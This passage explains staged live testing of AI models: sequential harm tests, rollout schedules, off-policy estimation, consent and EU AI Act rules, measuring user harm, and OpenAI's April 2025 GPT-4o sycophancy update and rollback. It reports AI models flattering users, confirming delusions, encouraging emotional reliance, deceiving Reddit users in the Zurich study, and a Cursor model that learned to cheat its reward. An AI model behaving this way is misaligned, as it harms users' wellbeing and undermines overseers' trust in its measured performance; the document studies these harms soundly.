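The company stops the test when L reaches 20. If the harm rate has not changed, the chance that L ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the company checks it. For example, if 10 cases were expected and 18 have occurred, L is about 12 and the test continues. One more case would raise L to about 24, and the company would stop the test.

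A company can stop a test for harm on less evidence than it needs to declare success, because a needless stop delays an improvement while staff investigate, whereas a false success gives a harmful version to everyone. If continuing with a harmful version would be ten times as bad as a needless pause, the company should pause once the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. It could lower the limit on L from 20 to 5, which roughly halves the time needed to detect a doubling of harm, but up to one in five harmless versions would then trigger a pause.

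Frequent checks for harm cannot help a bad version pass, because they can only stop the test, but they do pause good versions more often. If a team also checks frequently for success and stops at the first good result, it will approve more versions that aren't better. The company should therefore set the date of the success decision in advance or use a sequential test for that decision too.

### Raising the share and going back

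If a stage ends without a serious failure, the company can expose more users. The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at that point, and so the number of failures to expect in the next stage if the true rate is that high. This is one possible schedule for the invented assistant:

| Share of users | Days | Total user-days so far | Failure rate still possible | Failures in the next stage at that rate |
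|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 15 |
| 5% | 3 | 18 million | 1 in 6 million | 29 |
| 25% | 7 | 193 million | 1 in 64 million | 5 |
| 50% | 7 | 543 million | 1 in 181 million | 0.6 a day at full release |

If no failures have been seen, the last column is three times the next stage's user-days divided by all user-days so far. The riskiest step in this schedule is therefore the jump from 5% to 25%, even though the version has passed two stages by then. Adding a 10% stage in between would reduce that risk. The rule of three assumes that user-days are independent and that someone notices every failure.

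*Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Kohavi, Longbotham and colleagues, 2009), a guide by experimenters at Microsoft, recommends gradually raising the share of users who get the new version. Software analyses the results in near real time and automatically cuts that share to zero if the new version does significantly worse than the old one. Kohavi and colleagues argue that this lets a company try bolder changes.

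Automatic shutdown works for problems that software can count within minutes, such as crashes, slow replies and failed tool calls. It can't respond to a plausible but wrong medical answer until a person or a grading model has identified the error.

To be able to return to the baseline, the company must also keep the old version running and make sure it can handle whatever the new one leaves behind, such as altered project files or notes saved about a user. The company should rehearse the switch before the test begins and record who receives the new version, so that it can restore their files or correct bad advice.

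### Common harms and rare harms

Exposing 1% of the assistant's users gives a test group of one million people a day. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 of them each day, the company will see about 100 cases a day. If it affects 1 in 10 million, the company will see one case every ten days on average, and a two-week test has about a 25% chance of seeing none. The sequential test above would take very different times to detect a doubling of each rate:

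| Baseline rate of harm | Expected cases a day | Average time to detect a doubling | Extra people harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2 hours | 8 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 8 days | 8 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 78 days | 8 |

The last column is constant because the test needs about the same number of extra cases to detect a doubling, whatever the rate. A larger test would therefore detect the doubling sooner, but after about as many extra cases. If the company could count every case immediately and switch the version off at once, the size of the test would affect only how long detection took.

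Small tests protect people because companies respond slowly. Suppose staff need one more day to confirm the problem and withdraw the version. For the common harm, that day adds 100 cases in the 1% test but 10,000 at full release. For the rarest harm in the table, it adds 0.1 cases in the test and 10 at full release. Starting small is therefore most valuable for common harms, which a small test also detects quickly.

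A small test offers much less protection against rare harms. To show that a harm with a baseline rate of 1 in 10 million has risen by no more than a tenth, the 1% test would have to run for about 17 years. Even with a full release, this would take about two months, and old records would be the only comparison. Waiting for proof before release is therefore impractical, but a company that treats two weeks without incident as proof could expose everyone to rare harms. For severe harms, the company has to rely more on action filters and simulation, and investigate every case.

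### Using logged data to shrink a live test

A test exposes fewer people if each session provides more information. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, points out that when the old and new versions would take the same action, the user's response adds noise to the comparison but no information about the difference. The remedy borrows importance weights from off-policy evaluation. If a share p of sessions goes to the new policy π and the rest to the old policy π′, each outcome receives the weight

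w = (π(a|x) − π′(a|x)) / (p π(a|x) + (1−p) π′(a|x))

An action that both versions choose equally often has a weight of zero. Jeunen proves that the weighted estimate never has a higher variance than the usual comparison of averages when the best constant is subtracted from the outcomes.

The weighted test can need far fewer sessions when two versions are similar. Suppose the new assistant asks a clarifying question in 15% of sessions instead of 10% and is otherwise identical. If 80% of sessions succeed without a question and 90% with one, the overall success rate rises only from 81% to 81.5%. An ordinary test would need about 190,000 sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, while the weighted test would need about 700. The developer already knows how often each version asks a question, so the weighted test only has to estimate how much a question raises the success rate.

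In *Practical Improvements of A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2025) measured how much the method reduced variance in simulations with ten possible actions. With an even split, the variance fell by a factor of 19 when the two versions were similar, 2.8 when they were further apart and 1.1 when they were very different. A test with one-nineteenth of the variance needs about one-nineteenth as many users. The advantage shrank in longer interactions, as it does for other estimates based on importance weights. If the two versions never take the same action, the method gives the same estimate as an ordinary test. It therefore doesn't reduce the number of users needed when the new version does something the old one never did, which is also where new kinds of harm are most likely.

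Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, use old logs to plan the test itself. Instead of giving each session to one of the two versions, they choose actions from a third policy designed for the comparison. It picks an action more often if the two versions disagree about it and if its outcome is hard to predict:

q(a|x) ∝ |π(a|x) − π′(a|x)| × √s(x,a)

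Here, s is the average squared error in predicting the outcome. In simulated tests, the best version of this design needed 39% to 51% of the traffic of an ordinary A/B test to match its accuracy. With 10,000 interactions, it was 1.5 to 2.1 times as likely as the ordinary test to detect the effect.

A test with fewer sessions can still expose more people to the action under study. In the clarifying-question example, the optimal design needs about 390 sessions instead of 700, but it asks a question in 43% of them, so about 165 people would get the question, compared with about 90 in the weighted A/B test. In a similar case from Jeunen's work, a cautious old policy is tested against a new one that explores widely. Sending 81% of traffic to the new policy reduces the variance by 18% compared with an even split. For the same precision, the test needs 18% fewer people in total but exposes about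 33% more people to the new policy. If the new action could be harmful, the company should minimise the number of people who receive it instead of the total traffic.

Under the planned design, no user of a conversational product experiences the new version consistently, so the test cannot show how people respond to it over several weeks. Gupta and Maji also give every action a small probability, which protects the estimate but could expose users to an action that neither version would normally choose. An action filter would have to rule out dangerous actions.

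All these savings come from simulations. Jeunen warns that the figures indicate which method works better, not how much a company would save. Like other weighting methods, these methods suit a recommender, or a narrow choice such as whether to ask a question, better than whole replies from a language model.

Logs can also help a company decide whether to change how it assigns users to versions while a test is running. An *adaptive experiment* sends more users to whichever version seems to work better for people like them. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, by Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) at the research institute of the Brazilian bank Itaú, uses records of finished A/B tests to predict whether an adaptive experiment would help. In one of its artificial examples, a treatment raises success from 10% to 80% in one group, makes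 no difference in another and lowers success from 80% to 10% in a third. If the groups are equal in size, giving everyone the same version yields 47% success, while matching versions to groups yields 70%.

When users did not differ in their responses, adapting offered little benefit over choosing the better version for everyone. The simulated live stage used the same success probabilities as the old data, which Alves and colleagues describe as a best case. Real users may have changed since the earlier test.

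### What a short test misses

People may use a feature more at first because it is new. Suppose a version has a lasting effect of −1% on use, plus a novelty effect that starts at +5% and halves every week. A two-week test would show an average gain of nearly 2%. Analysts could see a warning sign by looking at each week separately, because the gain falls from 2.8% in the first to 0.9% in the second. The opposite can also happen when people dislike a change until they get used to it.

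Delayed harm, such as growing dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill handed over to a coding agent, is harder to detect because it may not appear in the early data. A company can continue the comparison after release by keeping a small random group of users, called a *long-term holdout*, on the old version. The comparison can't detect the harm until it appears, and everyone outside the holdout is exposed to the new version in the meantime. A company should not use a holdout to withhold an important safety fix.

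Standard A/B tests also assume that one user's version does not affect another user's outcome, and Sakhi and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their method. Suppose a new coding agent writes code that is harder to maintain. The agent lowers its users' success rate by 4 percentage points, and lowers everyone's by up to 4 more, in proportion to the share of teammates who use it. If the test splits each team evenly, users of the new version lose 6 points and the others lose 2. The test therefore shows a loss of 4 points, but everyone would lose 8 after a full release.

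Assigning whole teams to one version would measure the full loss of 8 points, but members of a team have similar outcomes, so each extra member adds less information. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 between members' outcomes, the test needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many people. The same problem affects social networks, where users see one another's posts, and marketplaces, where buyers compete for the same goods.

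### Consent and objections to experiments

Most A/B tests rely on general terms of service for consent, and users rarely know that they are taking part. In January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts went on to use about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote.

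The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that users might not have been able to give informed consent or opt out. It added that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US federal rules on human research. Kramer wrote that the benefits of the research might not have justified the anxiety it caused.

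The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended this kind of testing. Companies constantly change their products for everyone without measuring the effects, and the public rarely objects. Meyer used the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to see a test as more troubling than an untested change imposed on everyone.

*Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of this reaction, with 5,873 participants. People often rated a random comparison of two policies as inappropriate, even though others found it appropriate to give either policy to everyone. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that averaging could explain this. Suppose half of people rate policy A at 5 and B at 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3, but if people judge a test by the part they like least, everyone rates the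 test at 1. In *Critical Condition* (2020), the three found that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than its worst policy.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then asked the same people to rate both policies and the test, which rules out the averaging explanation. In five studies with 1,955 participants, people often disapproved of the test even when they approved of both policies. Some objections therefore seem to concern the experiment itself. These studies used imagined scenarios, so they can't show how many customers would object to a particular product test.

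Meyer's defence works only if the company could reasonably give either version to everyone. An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich did not meet that condition. Over several months ending in early 2025, they used AI-run accounts to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a language model had written them. Some accounts falsely claimed to be people such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, and some comments drew on guesses about the other person's age, gender and politics.

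The forum's moderators objected when they learned of the study, and the university issued the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study. They said that they had checked each comment for harm, and that people had to be unaware of the AI for the test to be realistic. They decided not to publish the results.

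A company comparing two ordinary versions of a search page can reasonably argue that general notice is enough. But it should ask for explicit consent if a test involves deception, deliberately influences people's emotions or includes vulnerable people. The company can still make a fair comparison by randomising among those who agree, though the results may not apply to those who refuse, and people who know about the test may behave differently.

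### European rules on real-world tests

The EU's AI Act requires consent for live tests of *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring and some credit decisions. The Act exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but not tests in real-world conditions.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, which gives the current text, a developer must submit a test plan to the national authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission. A test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. Many of the other conditions resemble the protective design described above:

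- The developer must appropriately protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
- Qualified people must oversee the test.
- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their personal data.
- After a serious incident, the developer must report it and fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the test. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system.

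The developer is liable for damage caused during the test. Under *Article 61*, participants must freely consent in advance, after receiving clear information about the test's purpose, duration and possible inconvenience, and about their rights. Law enforcement is exempt if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the participants.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends Article 60 to high-risk AI in more regulated products. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new testing provisions have applied since August 2, 2026. The regulation also postpones the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system's type. Companies can therefore test these systems on the public more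 than a year before they must meet the full requirements.

A new provision, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, allows member states to set up their own test schemes for AI in a separate list of products, including machinery and vehicles. These schemes must have an agreed test plan and most of the Article 60 safeguards, such as consent. They do not have to make the AI's outputs reversible, perhaps because some physical effects, such as collisions, cannot be undone.

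Article 60 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that are not yet on the market, so it will rarely apply to an A/B test of an update to a general chat assistant, a coding agent or a music recommender. Data-protection law still applies to such tests, but the AI Act does not require developers to get a test plan approved or to ask each participant for consent.

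## Measuring harm to users after release

A company can use a live test to stop a harmful version of an assistant only if it measures the harm. It is hard to tell whether an assistant has made someone more isolated or strengthened a false belief, so companies are tempted to rely on figures they already collect, such as ratings, return visits and time spent.

### Approval and engagement can rise with harm

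In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

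Some conversations also contained signs that users had already been harmed. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted against their values gave ratings well below average and often expressed regret. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users have noticed, but users who now believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to give a low rating. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so they don't show how these users would have rated a more careful reply.

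Return visits and time spent can also rise when users are harmed. Suppose people use an assistant for 30 minutes a day on average, and 1% of them become dependent and start using it for five hours. Average use rises by 9%, which looks like a more popular product. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It still tracked daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign of usefulness, although a dependent user returns at least as reliably as a satisfied one. OpenAI also promised better measures of long-term usefulness, after releasing a flattering GPT-4o update that users in an A/B test had seemed to like.

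### Choosing what to count

A company can count harmful replies or the people who receive them. It can also give more weight to severe cases, look separately at the group that fares worst, or follow people's lives outside the product. These measures can rank two versions of a system differently. In an invented example, two versions each serve 100,000 users who send 2 million messages in a week. Version A gives 400 harmful replies, ten each to 40 people. Version B gives 300, one each to 300 people. Each version has 1,000 users in a personal crisis, including all 40 of the people harmed by A and 15 of those harmed by B.

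| Measure | Version A | Version B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies per 100,000 messages | 20 | 15 | B |
| People affected per 100,000 users | 40 | 300 | A |
| Severity-weighted harm | 800 | 300 | B |
| Share of users in crisis affected | 4% | 1.5% | B |

In the third row, a single harmful reply counts as 1 and a run of ten to the same person counts as 20. If the company thought such a run was less than 7.5 times as bad as a single reply, A would score better. The weights are a moral judgment, so the company should set them in advance, as it does with a guardrail's margin.

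A rate per message can also improve when nobody is better off. If B's users sent twice as many harmless messages, B's rate would halve, but the same 300 people would have received a harmful reply. A rate per user depends on the period it covers. If 0.15% of users are affected each week and the user base is stable, the share affected over a year could range from 0.15%, if the same people are affected every week, to almost 8%, if different people are affected each week.

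None of the four rows shows what happened to users afterwards. A user may be unaffected by a harmful reply, or harmed by a series of replies that seem acceptable. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It also lists lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur even when no message is overtly unsafe. Measuring these harms requires following the same users over time and asking about their lives away from the chatbot.

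### OpenAI's estimates of distress and attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, estimated how many people show possible signs of serious distress in their chats. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, set one of these estimates beside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently announced. Multiplying the two gives the last column:

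| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together. The figures also describe users' condition, not ChatGPT's effect on them. Someone with signs of mania may have been ill before using ChatGPT, which may have helped them, harmed them or made no difference.

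To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each problem and good and bad replies to it. Outside mental-health experts reviewed the definitions, and a detection system then flagged matching conversations in live traffic. The post does not include the sample size or the system's error rates. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change significantly as its methods and users change.

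OpenAI's later work on deployment simulation counted replies that encourage emotional reliance, which does not show whether the share of attached users has changed from 0.15%. By October 2026, OpenAI had also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). The failure in that title comes from a separate report and concerns a different kind of measure, whether a safeguard worked when a person needed it.

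### Classifier errors at low rates

When a problem is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more healthy people than ill ones. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If 0.07% of a million users have these signs, the classifier finds 630 of the 700 real cases but also flags 999 other people. In total it flags 0.16% of users, more than twice the true rate.

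If the company knows both error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The formula gives 0.07%. But if the company believes the false-alarm rate is 0.12% when it is actually 0.10%, the result is 0.048%, about a third too low. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about 400,000 people who show no signs.

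It is easier to review a few hundred flagged cases and calculate what share are real than to find the cases the classifier missed, which are somewhere among the million users it did not flag. Reviewers are also scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

False alarms also accumulate with use. If a classifier has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each message, independently of the others, someone who sends 10 messages has a 1% chance of at least one false flag, and someone who sends 200 has an 18% chance. Heavy users would then appear more troubled even if they were no different from everyone else. Researchers have to rule this out before they conclude that heavy users are more troubled.

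### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used platform data, a survey and a randomised trial to study emotional use of ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect *affective cues*, such as a user seeking comfort or the assistant using a pet name. Five broad classifiers screened each conversation, and 20 narrower ones ran only when a related broad classifier had flagged the conversation.

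The platform analysis compared a random group of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with its heaviest users, defined as anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by messages on at least one day. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often. But even among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most people rarely or never triggered a given classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* warns that platform averages may therefore hide any effect on this small group.

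The survey drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random group and 1,743 from heavy users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. People who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real. But that comparison covered only about 400 people, and everyone in the survey had chosen to answer a pop-up.

Both the platform analysis and the survey are observational. Phang and colleagues followed heavy users over time and found that most changed little, while small groups showed more or fewer cues. They could not tell whether the model or events in the users' lives had caused these changes.

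### What the trial randomised

The trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, which produced nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

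The random assignments had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, according to the abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Phang and colleagues' earlier summary of the same trial reported better outcomes with voice than with text, after adjusting for time spent using the chatbot. But people chose how long to use it, and the version they were assigned may have influenced that choice. Adjusting for time spent can therefore create a difference between groups that randomisation had made comparable.

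The lack of a significant effect doesn't prove the versions are equally safe. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The trial was also too small to measure rare harms. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a group of 981 would include only one or two people with heightened emotional attachment. The trial excluded anyone who reported being under 18, and Phang and colleagues note that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes.

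Heavy use was correlated with worse outcomes. People who voluntarily used the chatbot more, whatever their assigned version, ended the trial lonelier, less social and more dependent, and reported more problematic use. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, for example by taking time away from friends. But people who were less social at the start also used the chatbot slightly more, and an event during the month, such as a breakup, could have increased both use and loneliness.

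The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was also modest, at −0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation between people. Adjusting for starting scores helps to account for people who were already isolated, but not for the breakup. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for instance by giving half of a group of volunteers a daily limit. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Showing such reminders to randomly chosen users would be a milder test, provided the reminders changed how long people stayed.

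On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the month-long trial than at the start. The trial had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT, so nobody can say how much of either change came from using it.

### Studies of real conversations in 2026

Sharma and colleagues studied a main sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe cases typically involved Claude emphatically confirming a belief that the user had brought, such as being the target of a conspiracy, and Claude rarely invented the false belief itself.

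The rate varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. A company could therefore lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers, without lowering the rate for any topic.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had been harmed. They found evidence that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and evidence that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. These rates are probably too low because people who regret something later may never return to tell the chatbot.

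The published validation leaves some doubt about how accurately the larger model grades severe cases. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every case except the severe ones. Severe cases are rare in ordinary traffic, so that grader would pass this check almost every time. Checking how often the model and the human agreed on severe cases would be more informative. Sharma and colleagues also advise against treating their rates as precise.

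A second Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measured how often Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised the user excessively. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but the rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones, so Anthropic chose to work on them first. Claude was also sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back (18% against 9%).

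Independent researchers can't sample a company's traffic, so some have started with people who report harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed logs from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. In every case, the chatbot had expressed romantic love or close friendship and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Such logs show whole histories that an analysis of single conversations would miss. But every participant had reported harm. If chatbots made the same claims just as often to people who came to no harm, the claims would not explain why some users were harmed and others were not.

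Clinical evidence also leaves the cause of harm uncertain. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors described a patient whose delusions a chatbot had supported. They considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, found that problematic chatbot use correlates with mental-health symptoms. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the reported cases can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it does.

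### Comparison groups

The share of rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise took place over several months, so the new models may not be the cause. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Changes in topic alone could not explain the trend, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

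Random assignment would separate the effect of a model from these other changes. A large company could detect small effects on the signs that OpenAI counts. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a test needs about 2.3 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative increase. A test on 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would give the new version to 8 million people.

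Even a randomised comparison can mislead if the version of the assistant affects what people write. A warmer version may encourage more people to mention suicidal thoughts they already had, which would raise the measured rate although nobody was worse off and some people might have received help. A colder version could lower the rate by discouraging people from mentioning them. The company can reduce this problem by separately measuring how well the assistant replies to people who disclose distress, but those people would still differ between the versions.

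Surveys outside the chat are less exposed to this problem. A company could ask consenting users in both groups about their sleep, social contact and mental health before the test and several months later. It should also contact people who have stopped using the product, since weekly usage figures don't include someone who has ended up in hospital or left in distress. If harmed users are less likely to answer, the survey will still underestimate the harm.

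### From a discovered harm to a guardrail

A company can use a harm found after release as a guardrail metric for the next version once it can measure that harm the same way in both versions. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests it runs before each release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first results. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% for mental health.

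Those gains probably exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so the old version was certain to score badly. The company estimated that bad replies in live traffic fell by 65% for mental health and 80% for emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new version with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies across the three areas. They agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of judgments, which limits how small a difference between versions any grader based on their opinions can detect.

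Anthropic used its finding about relationships to train and test its next models. It wrote artificial conversations that copied the ways users had pushed back, and trained the models on them. It then had the new models continue real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The models also differed in many other ways, so Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to the new training data.

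Outsiders can build such tests too. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to create 677 test histories, and had newer models continue them. The models still showed behaviours typical of these spirals. Because the histories run over many turns, they can reveal a model that behaves well at first but worse later. Transcripts from 18 people cannot cover every way a spiral might develop, so passing the test would not show that a model is safe.

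The live test also needs to measure harms that were already tested before release. Emotional reliance had been among OpenAI's standard tests for months when GPT-5.4 came out, but replies that encourage it were still about 20 per 100,000 more common than with GPT-5.2. Replaying old conversations had not predicted this increase. Suppose OpenAI had set a limit of 3 extra bad replies per 100,000 and run a randomized comparison with 200,000 independent replies from each model. It would have measured an increase of about 20 per 100,000, with a margin of error of about 9, and the new model would have failed.

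Once developers train a model to do well on a harm measure, the measure becomes less reliable. A model might learn to add a sentence about talking to friends, which raises its score, but still encourage reliance in the rest of the reply. The company should keep the guardrail's grader and some of its test cases out of training, and have clinicians read a random sample of replies. When it changes the grader or the definition of harm, it should rescore the baseline's stored replies. Otherwise, a stricter definition could make a new model look more harmful than the baseline when it isn't.

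## Company accounts of learning from live users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without a release test for flattery. The update did well in the tests OpenAI ran and reached all users, but it lasted only a few days. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, trains two of its models on the reactions of live users. It reports gains, although one model learned to cheat. Both companies have published accounts of what they did, and *The New York Times* has added details that OpenAI left out.

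### A new reward for GPT-4o

To update a model in ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal replies and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and their weights affect how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the model's memory and added fresher data.

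Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while new signals give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the new signals have a total weight of λ and the main signal has a weight of 1 − λ, the frank reply scores 0.8 − 0.2λ and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3λ, so training favours flattery once λ exceeds 0.4. Three new signals with a weight of 0.15 each would look harmless if engineers tested them one at a time, but their combined weight of 0.45 would make training favour flattery.

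The example is only an analogy, because OpenAI's post does not include the real weights and a change to memory isn't a reward signal. But OpenAI said that memory made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Four checks before release

OpenAI tested the combined model as well as its parts:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
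| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus replies on suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in use | Some testers found it slightly off |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes the same process from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version that employees called HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI released HH even though the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it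 was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

OpenAI's offline tests did not detect the problem because none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but the release process did not yet include their work. Testing for sycophancy was already feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

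The A/B test failed for a different reason. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used those ratings to judge it. If the training worked, the test was likely to go well whether the model had become more helpful or more flattering. A larger test would have had the same problem. Measuring whether users returned daily was no better, because people may also come back for flattery.

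Only the hands-on testers noticed the fault, but they couldn't block the release. OpenAI trusted favourable figures from users over the impressions of a few testers, and later called this "the wrong call". Whether the decision was unreasonable at the time depends partly on how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI did not report.

Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers have doubts about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. When they have doubts, the chance that the update is bad is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. Now suppose the bad updates flatter users and do well in 90% of A/B tests, while good updates do well in 60%. A favourable result then raises the chance that the update is bad from 31% to 40%. OpenAI treated the favourable A/B result as a reason to discount the testers' doubts, but if the testers suspected flattery, the result should have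 slightly increased the company's concern.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched the early results over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The product had 500 million weekly users, and the update was in full use for about three days before the rollback began.

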